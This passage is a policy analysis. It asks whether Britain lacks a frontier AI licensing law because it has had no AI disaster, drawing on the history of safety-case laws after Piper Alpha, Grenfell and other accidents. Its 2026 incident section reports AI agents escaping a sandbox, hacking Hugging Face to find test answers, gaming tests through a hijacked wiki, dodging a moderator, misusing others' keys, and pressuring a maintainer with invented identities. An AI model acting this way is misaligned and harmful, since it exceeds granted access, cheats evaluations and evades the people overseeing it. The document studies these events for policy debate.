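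A coalition of 25 civil society groups warned about the dangers of cutting nuclear safety rules and said the taskforce's interim proposals lacked "credibility and rigour", according to e-mc2.gr's *UK ‘most expensive place’ to build nuclear power, review finds*. Fingleton answered that simpler regulation could maintain or improve safety, but a few years without a nuclear accident would not settle the disagreement.

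The Chancellor accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in principle at the 2025 Budget. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that nuclear projects will have one lead regulator immediately and that ministers expect to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

Ministers promised AI legislation in July 2024 and had introduced none by the end of that year, before the taskforce existed, so its report cannot explain that initial delay. The report may have made ministers more wary of new licensing schemes afterwards, but they continued preparing one for self-driving vehicles.

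### High-rise buildings

Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 five years after the Grenfell Tower fire. In England, the Act's rules for occupied buildings apply to those at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall with at least two homes. The "principal accountable person", often the building's owner or management company, must assess the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire, take all reasonable steps to control them, and explain in a safety case report how it has done so.

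The duty holder must tell the Building Safety Regulator when it has written the report, and supply a copy on request. The regulator also calls buildings in for assessment and issues a certificate if it is satisfied that the duty holder is meeting its main duties. Residents of an existing block don't have to move out while they wait for the certificate, because emptying thousands of homes until officials had read the reports would have been impractical. For existing blocks, the scheme therefore works more like a submission law than an offshore safety case.

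The rule is stricter for new blocks, whose developers need the regulator's approval before construction starts and a completion certificate before residents move in. The regulator bases both decisions mainly on whether the design and the finished building comply with building regulations, so Parliament again used permission and safety cases for separate purposes. An AI law could similarly require approval for new models only, and a written safety case for models already in use.

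### Self-driving vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, after a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms. It requires a vehicle to be authorised before it can legally drive itself with nobody watching the road. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" by having a feature that can drive it safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The authorisation then specifies the places and circumstances in which the feature passes.

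Every authorised vehicle must have a company or person who takes responsibility for how it drives and has a good reputation, enough money and the necessary competence. A journey with no responsible person in the vehicle also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle applications on the transport secretary's behalf.

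The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport asked for a definition of that phrase, but *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the draft principles, acknowledges that no clear one emerged. The department therefore proposes to test for particular behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions.

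Ministers have not yet decided whether an application for authorisation must include a safety case. The Act leaves the form and content of applications to later regulations. In December 2025 the department was still asking what evidence companies should provide, and in June 2026 it said it would consult on the details of the process later.

Safety cases are already part of the wider scheme in two other ways. One is through type approval, which a vehicle needs before authorisation and which checks that the model meets technical standards. For type approval, the department plans to judge self-driving vehicles against a new United Nations regulation that requires a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Countries adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).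 The department expected it to take effect in early 2027.

Companies that want to run driverless pilots before the full scheme starts must also provide a documented safety case. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), it must show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk to its users and others on the road. Officials assess it alongside the company's safety management system, maintenance and plans for dealing with incidents. A successful applicant gets a legal order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The order can require the company to report safety incidents, with a first report due within 24 hours of learning of one.

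A pilot that carries passengers should also have a separate permit, which companies have been able to apply for since 15 May 2026. In London the government issues the permit but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Uber and the British company Wayve launched a taxi service there on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences, with a licensed driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. In October, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) said that no city in Europe yet had a fully driverless passenger service.

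The main authorisation scheme is not in force either. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Britain has therefore enacted the principle that self-driving vehicles need permission, but has little experience of applying it.

### Why this AI law was easier to pass

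Ministers regard these vehicles as AI. In a statement to Parliament, the Department for Transport (2025) called them "a core example" of how the technology could benefit the public. The Conservative government that passed the Act had declined a year earlier to propose a general AI law, and Labour has continued to implement the Act. Both parties have supported requiring permission before use for one kind of AI, so a general aversion to such laws cannot fully explain why Britain has no frontier AI law.

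The Act also weakens the method explanation, because Parliament required authorisation before anyone had agreed how to measure a careful and competent driver, and left the regulator and ministers to work that out over the following years. They can, however, compare a self-driving car with human drivers on the same roads. A frontier AI regulator would lack that advantage, because a general-purpose model has no single task to compare, and its developer cannot list in advance all the circumstances in which people will use it.

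Self-driving companies also had a strong reason to want this law. Existing road law is based on vehicles having a driver, so a company could not run a commercial driverless service without new rules or special exemptions. Authorisation gives these companies access to a market that the government has estimated could be worth up to £42 billion by 2035. Frontier AI developers can already release their models in Britain without permission, and a licensing law would take that freedom away.

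## The disasters behind Britain's safety case laws

Barrell, the first head of HSE's offshore safety division, wrote in 1992 that it often takes a major accident to make industry, government and legislators examine the weaknesses in existing rules. The disaster explanation for the missing AI law depends on his claim being generally true. A well-known accident came before each of the main safety case laws, which seems to support it.

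Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studied these events in the 1990s, described them as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and said the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. John Kingdon, who brought the term into wide use in the 1980s, thought they seldom changed policy on their own. He argued that an accident draws attention to a problem, and a law follows if someone already has a workable proposal and politicians are willing to adopt it.

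| Accident | Deaths | Inquiry | Main proposals | Law that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, October 1957 | None at the time | Sir William Penney, then Sir Alexander Fleck | Correct the failings of the Atomic Energy Authority | Nuclear licensing Act 1959 | Under two years |
| Flixborough, June 1974 | 28 | A court of inquiry, then an expert committee | Identify hazardous sites, control them and plan for emergencies | Major hazards regulations 1984 | Ten and a half years |
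| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | 167 | Lord Cullen | Safety cases that a single regulator must accept | Offshore regulations 1992 | Four years |
| Clapham Junction, December 1988 | 35 | Anthony Hidden | Better control of signalling work and staff hours | Railway regulations 1994, largely because of privatisation | Five years |
| Ladbroke Grove, October 1999 | 31 | Lord Cullen | Official approval of train operators' safety cases, and a new accident investigator | Revised regulations 2000, new investigator 2005 | One to six years |
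| Grenfell Tower, June 2017 | 72 | Dame Judith Hackitt's review and Sir Martin Moore-Bick's inquiry | Safety cases for high-rise housing | Building Safety Act 2022 | Nearly five years |

### Windscale and the operator that needed no licence

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. On 10 October 1957 the core of one of its reactors caught fire and released radioactive material into the surrounding area. Nobody died in the fire, though researchers later estimated that the radiation may have caused about 100 fatal cancers.

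The Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran the plant, appointed one of its own senior scientists, Sir William Penney, to investigate. According to the abstract of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, his committee interviewed 37 people in nine days. The public could not read the full report until 1988. In November 1957 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck to recommend fixes for the Authority's organisational failings. Macmillan also told MPs that the accident had "no bearing on the safety of the nuclear power stations being built", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament.

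Fifteen months later, ministers asked the same MPs to make those power stations subject to licensing. But the bill exempted government departments and the Atomic Energy Authority, so Windscale would not have needed a licence even if the Act had been in force in 1957. Reginald Maudling, who introduced the bill, explained in Hansard (1959) that one part of government should not license another, and that no inspectorate could supervise the Authority's experimental reactors without knowing as much about them as the Authority did. The prime minister would instead direct the Authority to cooperate with the inspectors and follow their code as far as practicable.

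Maudling did not mention Windscale in his opening speech. His main reasons for the bill were that the state electricity industry was building several nuclear stations, that private companies were starting to own reactors, and that the law on compensation was unclear. The bill made operators liable for radiation damage even if they had not been negligent, and required each to have £5 million of cover. Parliament would deal with any claims beyond that.

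The Windscale fire must have been on MPs' minds, and it probably helped the bill pass easily. But the fire had not caused mass casualties, and ministers were mainly preparing for a new commercial industry. Sir Frank Soskice, speaking for the Labour opposition, doubted that anyone yet knew enough to foresee all the risks, but he did not see this as a reason to delay. Parliament was evidently willing to license a technology before it fully understood the danger.

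### Flixborough and the European deadline

On 1 June 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant near the village of Flixborough in Lincolnshire. Several tonnes of flammable cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 workers. The blast damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories (Williams 1992, in *Major Hazards*).

Factory inspectors had already written about the danger of such accidents in their annual reports for 1967 and 1971, partly because they had studied incidents abroad. But serious work on a law began only after the Flixborough explosion, which is good evidence that the explosion helped prompt it.

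A committee under Lord Robens proposed a single general safety law in 1972, and Parliament was already considering the bill that became the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 when the Flixborough plant exploded. The explosion therefore did not cause the Act, though people sometimes list the Act among its results.

After the explosion, the government set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. The committee proposed identifying dangerous sites, making operators assess and control their risks, and limiting the harm from accidents through emergency plans and controls on building nearby. Regulations in 1982 required companies to tell HSE about sites holding large amounts of dangerous substances. British officials were also planning to make the operators of the largest sites submit a detailed survey of their hazards.

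European law then overtook this plan. In July 1976 a pesticide plant at Seveso in Italy had released a toxic cloud that contaminated almost 2,000 hectares and led to the deaths of more than 70,000 animals. The European Community adopted a directive on major hazards in 1982, after negotiations in which Britain pressed for its own approach. Ministers implemented it through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which they laid before Parliament in December 1984. The minister Peter Bottomley described the document companies had to submit as a "written report, or safety case" (Hansard, 1984).

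Flixborough thus started the British work on the regulations, while the directive determined much of their final content and obliged ministers to finish them. The disaster did not lead to licensing. The advisory committee had warned in 1979 that strongly interventionist licensing would shift responsibility from the operator to the regulator and discourage innovation. This expert advice decided how strict the 1984 regulations would be. They let HSE demand more information but did not require it to accept the report.

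### Offshore safety before Piper Alpha

Britain had already legislated after one offshore disaster. In December 1965 the *Sea Gem*, a steel barge that BP had converted into a drilling rig, sank off Lincolnshire with the loss of 13 lives. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) reports the inquiry's finding that safety procedures could be enforced only by revoking the company's licence. Parliament responded with an Act in 1971 that created the post of offshore installation manager, with powers like those of a ship's captain. Ministers then made separate regulations on subjects such as construction, emergency procedures and operational safety.

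Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the 1971 law that followed the *Sea Gem* accident as a rigid set of regulations that applied equally to all installations and that inspectors enforced. Piper Alpha was also a fatal accident in the North Sea offshore industry, but the law that followed it in 1992 was nearly the opposite.

In September 1978 the Labour government asked a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, a safety consultant, to review the offshore rules. The committee reported in March 1980 with 62 recommendations, one of which dealt with safety assessments during the design and construction of installations. It also wanted a single agency in charge, because responsibility was split between the Department of Energy, the Department of Trade and the health and safety authorities.

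The members disagreed about which agency it should be. Most chose the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. The two trade union members, Roger Lyons and John Miller, wanted HSE instead, because they thought a department that sponsored an industry should not also police its safety.

Ministers sided with the majority. Hamish Gray, the energy minister, argued in Parliament that offshore work was unlike anything on land, and that safety inspectors needed to work alongside the department's geologists and reservoir engineers (Hansard, 1980). In *Other price of Britain's oil*, the criminologist W. G. Carson compared offshore safety with early factory regulation and found that the argument for leaving control to those closest to the technology was old.

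Gray said the government had rejected only one of the 62 recommendations. By February 1981 the department was effectively in charge of offshore safety, helped by four inspectors on loan from HSE, as the energy secretary told MPs (Hansard, 1981).

A much larger disaster followed in March 1980, just after the committee reported, when the Norwegian accommodation rig *Alexander Kielland* capsized, killing 123 people, 24 of them British. Ministers did not introduce offshore safety cases, despite the accident and the committee's recent proposals. Norway held the main inquiry because the rig was Norwegian.

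### What went wrong on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, a pump stopped working on the Piper Alpha platform. It was one of two that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that comes from natural gas. The night shift tried to start the other pump, which had been shut down for maintenance. They did not know that its safety valve was missing or that the temporary cover in its place was not leak-tight. Condensate escaped and exploded. According to Vielvoye (1990), the explosion cut the main power supply and disabled the control room, and larger explosions followed.

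The Piper Alpha disaster killed 165 of the 226 men on the platform and two men on a rescue vessel, according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*. Many died in the accommodation block. Lord Cullen concluded that fewer might have died if someone had told the men there to get out any way they could.

Occidental, the platform's operator, had warnings before the disaster. A worker had died on Piper Alpha in September 1987, after failures in the same permit system through which the night shift should have learned about the missing valve. The Department of Energy investigated, and a court fined the company. In a 2018 speech covered by Energy Voice, Cullen recalled that Occidental's managers had also received several reports about the potential for a disaster and had not accepted them.

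The department inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". He partly blamed staff shortages and poor guidance, but also doubted whether this type of inspection could ever test how well a company managed safety. Hiring more inspectors to check the same rules would not have answered that criticism.

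None of this had persuaded ministers that the system needed replacing. In December 1988, five months after the disaster, the minister Peter Morrison told MPs that the offshore regime closely reflected the Burgoyne committee's recommendations (Hansard, 1988). Frank Dobson, Labour's energy spokesman, later suggested that almost nothing had been done about them. They were partly talking about different recommendations. Ministers had put one department in charge, as most of the committee wanted, but Dobson was asking about its call for goal-setting rules.

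### Why Lord Cullen chose the safety case

A week after the explosion, the energy secretary appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead a public inquiry. It sat for 180 days, ending in February 1990, according to The National Archives' *Piper Alpha Public Inquiry*. The government published his report on 12 November 1990 and immediately accepted all 106 recommendations.

The most important was that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation, and that new installations should not start work until the regulator had accepted it. Cullen had several reasons:

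- The existing rules told companies which solutions to use, so they went out of date and discouraged better ideas.
- A company could concentrate on complying with the rules and neglect dangers that the rules did not mention.
- Major accidents often come from several faults coinciding, so a rule against the last accident may not prevent the next one.

In his 1996 lecture, Cullen illustrated the last point with the Hartley Colliery disaster of 1862. A broken engine beam blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, the law required a second exit from every seam. That was a good remedy for a mine with one shaft, but no single piece of equipment would have dealt with everything that went wrong on Piper Alpha.

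The 1984 chemical regulations gave Cullen a British model for the safety case. He went further by requiring the regulator to accept each one, because of the particular hazards offshore. Barrell added that workers on an isolated platform were exceptionally vulnerable if an accident escalated. He also thought it would be inconsistent to make a company demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate without the regulator deciding whether it had done so.

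Norwegian examples also inspired several of Cullen's proposals, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway. The *Alexander Kielland* disaster may therefore have influenced British law after all, through the changes Norway made in response, but only a decade later.

The oil companies did not oppose the main proposals. Their trade association had suggested a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. It expected its members to have spent £750 million on safety between the disaster and the end of 1990. Because the companies were already paying for improvements, they had less to lose from a law requiring them.

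### From the Department of Energy to HSE

Cullen recommended moving offshore safety to HSE, as the two trade unionists had urged ten years earlier. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that both the Burgoyne majority and Cullen had reached their conclusions "on balance", and that the industry had become more complex in the meantime (Hansard, 1990). He also said that Cullen had found no evidence of the department putting production before safety. If so, the move was made more to have one specialist regulator with experience of judging how companies manage safety than to address a conflict of interest.

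HSE took over offshore regulation in April 1991. According to Barrell, the government planned to raise spending on it from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. In March 1992 Parliament passed the Offshore Safety Act, which let ministers replace the old rules with goal-setting regulations. The safety case regulations followed later that year.

Platforms that were already working and had submitted a safety case could continue without an accepted one until 30 November 1995, more than seven years after the explosion. By then HSE had accepted 225 safety cases and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE accepted many of them only after companies promised major improvements.

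Piper Alpha is the best British evidence for the disaster explanation. Ministers had kept the Department of Energy in charge after an earlier inquiry and were still defending the regime months after the explosion, but in 1990 they agreed to replace it completely. The explosion doesn't fully explain the change, though, because by then Britain also had several years' experience with safety reports at chemical sites.

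### Two rail crashes and a tower fire

On 12 December 1988 a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people. A technician had left a loose wire in the signalling system. Anthony Hidden, a barrister, led the inquiry and made 93 recommendations, many about signalling work, staff hours and equipment to stop trains passing red signals.

Privatisation was the immediate reason for the 1994 railway safety case regulations, because it would let companies with little railway experience run trains or maintain track. The Independent reported a warning from Sir John Cullen, chair of the Health and Safety Commission (not the judge of the same surname), that accidents could become more frequent and more severe without tight controls. A transport minister later told Parliament that the government had carried out the commission's safety recommendations in full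 (Hansard, 1996).

Clapham may have made ministers more receptive to the warning, and the offshore regulations gave them a recent example to copy. But even without the crash, a plan to sell the railway would have raised the same question of who was responsible for safety. The railway regulations therefore look more like a precaution against a foreseeable danger than a response to a disaster.

The Ladbroke Grove rail crash changed how the safety case regime worked but did not create it, since safety cases were already compulsory when two trains collided there, in London, on 5 October 1999. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400 (Turner, 2024). Lord Cullen led this inquiry too, and his recommendations included having the official railway inspectorate assess and approve train operators' safety cases, according to Thompsons Solicitors. Ministers had already rewritten the regulations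 in 2000, before he reported. An independent accident investigation branch followed in 2005.

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, reviewed the building regulations for the government and recommended in 2018 that those responsible for high-rise housing should make safety cases. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, two years before the public inquiry under Sir Martin Moore-Bick published its final report.

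Before Grenfell, a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people but did not lead to a law. The coroner urged ministers in 2013 to review the fire safety guidance for buildings, but they had not finished doing so when Grenfell burned. Six deaths may have been too few to prompt a law. Hackitt's background may also help explain why one followed Grenfell, because she came from the organisation that had been judging safety cases for decades and knew how to apply them to a new industry.

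### Laws that came before a disaster

Parliament has also required permission for activities that had caused no comparable accident. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had recommended a licensing authority in 1984, six years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The main concern was the moral status of embryos, so the Act is arguably too different from the safety case laws to count against the disaster explanation.

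That answer does not work for genetically modified organisms, where safety was central. From 1978, laboratories had to notify the authorities before carrying out genetic manipulation. The Environmental Protection Act 1990 then provided for consents to release modified organisms into the environment, and European directives of the same year required similar controls. Scientists had publicly called for caution in the 1970s, and officials acted while the danger was still hypothetical.

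Ministers introduced asbestos licensing through regulations made in 1983. It is a different sort of exception, because asbestos kills through diseases that develop over decades rather than in a sudden accident. Deaths that accumulate slowly can evidently create enough pressure for a permissioning law.

A defender might still narrow the claim to safety cases that need a regulator's acceptance. The offshore regulations fit that version well, but the railway regulations do not. The narrower claim is also less useful, since an AI law need not require safety cases of that kind.

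### When an accident leads to a law

A British disaster is therefore not necessary for a permissioning law, and Lakanal House shows that it is not sufficient either. The number of deaths is also a poor guide to what Parliament will do. Four teenagers drowned on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and two years later Parliament passed an Act to license adventure activity centres. The 28 deaths at Flixborough led, after more than ten years, to a law that required no licence.

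Accidents have had the most effect when an authoritative inquiry identified a failure in the rules, experts already knew of a plausible remedy, and Parliament could impose it on the operator. Piper Alpha met all these conditions. Its operator, Occidental, was American, but the platform stood in British waters and could not produce oil there if the regulator refused permission. Parliament had no such power over the operator of the *Alexander Kielland*.

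The same combination quickly produced regulations in Australia. After a 1998 accident at Esso's Longford gas plant, the state of Victoria made safety case regulations in June 2000 and gave about fifty sites two years to comply (Cooke and Sheers, *Safety Case Implementation*, 2003).

A disaster may not lead to a safety case law even when there is an inquiry, a known remedy and an operator within the law's reach, because politicians must also want the law. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor 2011) described the pressure on the American regulator to copy the British safety case, but the regulator chose a different system. Although the accident happened outside the European Union, the EU responded with its 2013 directive on offshore safety, which led to Britain's 2015 regulations.

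Parliament licensed nuclear power stations, embryo research and self-driving vehicles while each activity was new and still small. Chemical plants, oil platforms and high-rise housing were already widespread, and their owners faced safety case laws only after people had died. This difference is rough, and with so few cases it could be a coincidence. People also remember accidents partly because laws followed them, which makes disasters look more influential than they are.

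Frontier AI was new, but by July 2024, when ministers promised binding rules, companies had already released general-purpose models to many millions of users. In that respect the developers were closer to the oil companies of 1980 than to the electricity boards of 1959, so the lack of a disaster may have mattered more for AI than it did for nuclear power.

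## Whether AI has had a comparable disaster

Britain has not had an AI disaster comparable to the accidents that preceded its older safety laws. In 2026 there were several near misses, and a cyberattack in which AI's role is still unclear. Ministers responded with statements, money and a narrow change to cyber law. The year is therefore a good test of whether Britain has no AI licensing law because it has had no AI disaster.

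### What would count

An AI event comparable to Piper Alpha or Grenfell would have four features:

- **Attributable harm:** investigators can trace deaths, injuries or heavy damage to an AI system.
- **A single visible event:** the public learns of the harm all at once.
- **An identifiable operator:** a known company or public body controlled the system, so a law could have made it the duty holder.
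- **A public inquiry:** someone independent examines the evidence and publishes what went wrong, including any failure in the rules.

The definition leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as fraud or bad medical advice, even if the total is large. It is also strict, since the Windscale fire killed nobody at the time and the plant's operator chose the investigator. The inquiry test differs from the other three because ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, so the absence of one may reflect their reluctance more than the seriousness of the event.

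A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, suggests how much harm might count as a comparable disaster. It would make developers report events that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, and some others regardless of the harm they cause, such as a loss of control, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Flixborough, Piper Alpha, Clapham, Ladbroke Grove and Grenfell all pass the ten-death threshold, and no AI incident described below comes near it.

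### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents worked in a sandbox, a test environment whose only connection to the internet was through a server that supplied software packages.

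OpenAI (2026) said that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used passwords and keys found on the public internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in and download private data and four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

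The known harm was stolen data and the work of repairing the systems. OpenAI said the break-in did not affect its customers' data. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI's later technical report shows that the company had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting online without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the same hacking test, but advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the package server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents got online again. It did not link its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

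Outsiders still can't be sure this account is complete. OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but it set the terms. The researchers had a few days on site, and their review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

### The second incident, reported in September

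In early September Reuters reported that other OpenAI agents had taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips for cheating on the tests OpenAI had set them. A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison shows that a volunteer moderator began deleting the pages on 2 June. When the agents detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ".

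These agents had permission to use the web, although people often describe this as a second escape. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that they misused that access rather than breaking out of a sandbox. At some of the other sites, agents used other people's access keys to collect crime statistics from the FBI that were already public.

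The harm was small, mainly a vandalised website and a moderator's wasted time. OpenAI's silence was more serious. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out. It sent a report to the European Commission, which can require one under EU law, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

### An incident inside the British government

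The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given AI agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

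The Institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting harm. It admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Of the year's agent incidents, this one had the operator that a British law would most clearly have covered, but that operator was the government's own testing body.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

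On the night of Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected a cyberattack and took services offline as a precaution. Payments continued and the department had no evidence of stolen personal details, according to Pylas's *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026). But some claimants reported late or missing payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026).

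Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". The same day, Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government has not named the attacker or the model. Without knowing the model, nobody can tell whether a licensing law would have applied to its developer.

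| Incident | Attributable harm | Single visible event | Identifiable operator | Public inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen data and repair work | Yes | OpenAI | No; outside review on OpenAI's terms |
| German wiki | Vandalism and wasted time | No; it lasted weeks and came out later | OpenAI | No |
| AISI's own test | None found | No; the Institute disclosed it afterwards | The Institute | No; the Institute planned an outside review |
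| Department for Work and Pensions | Days of lost online services; AI's share unknown | Yes | Unknown | No; government investigation under way |

None of these events meets the definition. The attack on the department affected the British public most, but it had no known developer to hold responsible. OpenAI was clearly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, but the victim was another technology company and nobody died.

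### What Britain did in response

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Hugging Face on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether ministers were considering legal requirements.

Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. This is plausible but a weak reason not to legislate, because good practice might have prevented Piper Alpha too, and Lord Cullen recommended making companies show in advance that they would follow it.

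Narayan also announced that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build an "agentic AI incident response capability", meaning a team and procedures for dealing with AI agents that cause serious trouble. He did not say how much each would get. Rough presents the new capability as a response to the incidents, although the money comes from the Defence Investment Plan, which covers much more than AI.

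On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an incident that could spread faster and further than those the government usually handles. Ministers would also look at how to identify and report near misses. Unlike a permissioning regime, the response team would act only after something had gone wrong.

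In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the Institute's role to that of the factory inspectors Parliament created in 1833 and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office also quoted his message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This instruction is close to the central rule of a permissioning regime, except that the developer judges whether its own controls are adequate.

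MPs began a long-term inquiry into AI safety the next day, with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The inquiry is about policy, unlike Cullen's judge-led investigation of one event.

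The October Budget then provided £130 million for AI cyber defence and another £120 million for the Institute (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The agent incidents were probably not the only reason for the funding, because software flaws had forced government websites across Europe offline the week before. The Institute did not get a veto like the one the offshore regulator received after Piper Alpha.

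Burnham responded more broadly to the November attack. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also called for an international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. At home, the government would amend its cyber bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Khan objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws".

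The public favoured regulation well before these incidents. In a survey from late 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. The survey can't show whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind, but it shows that ministers already had public support for regulation without a disaster.

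### The argument for waiting

People who want to wait for evidence of harm can point out that early laws may regulate the wrong thing. Most proposals in 2024 concerned testing models before release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. Without anyone dying, lawmakers learned more about where to intervene between 2024 and 2026.

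A licensing law could also delay useful products, favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and prove hard to repeal. Meanwhile, ministers can act on harms that have already appeared. Before the summer, Narayan told MPs that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. On this view, the incidents of 2026 are reassuring, because testing exposed dangerous behaviour while the damage was still small.

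### The argument against waiting

The reply is that some harms may be too large or irreversible to learn from. After Flixborough, Britain could rebuild the plant and spend ten years improving the rules, but it could not do that after losing control of an AI system able to resist being switched off, or after a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

A record without disasters is also weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. If the chance of one were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Waiting makes regulation harder. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, observed in 1980 that a technology is easy to change before people understand its effects, but expensive to change once they depend on it.

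Defenders of waiting can answer that a large enough imagined harm would justify almost any restriction, however unlikely the harm or ineffective the law. They are right that the size of the harm can't settle the matter alone. It also matters how likely a catastrophe is, how much a British law would reduce that likelihood, and whether smaller accidents would give enough warning. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some warnings come first. But OpenAI failed to act on several of them, and it has said that the reasoning of its newer model Astra reveals much less about possible misbehaviour.

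Both sides have reason to support a duty to report incidents. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence needs a reliable way to get it, and the German wiki showed that a developer may stay silent. British employers already have to report certain dangerous occurrences at work even when nobody is hurt. A similar duty for AI developers would cost far less than licensing and would not require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

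### How much the missing disaster explains

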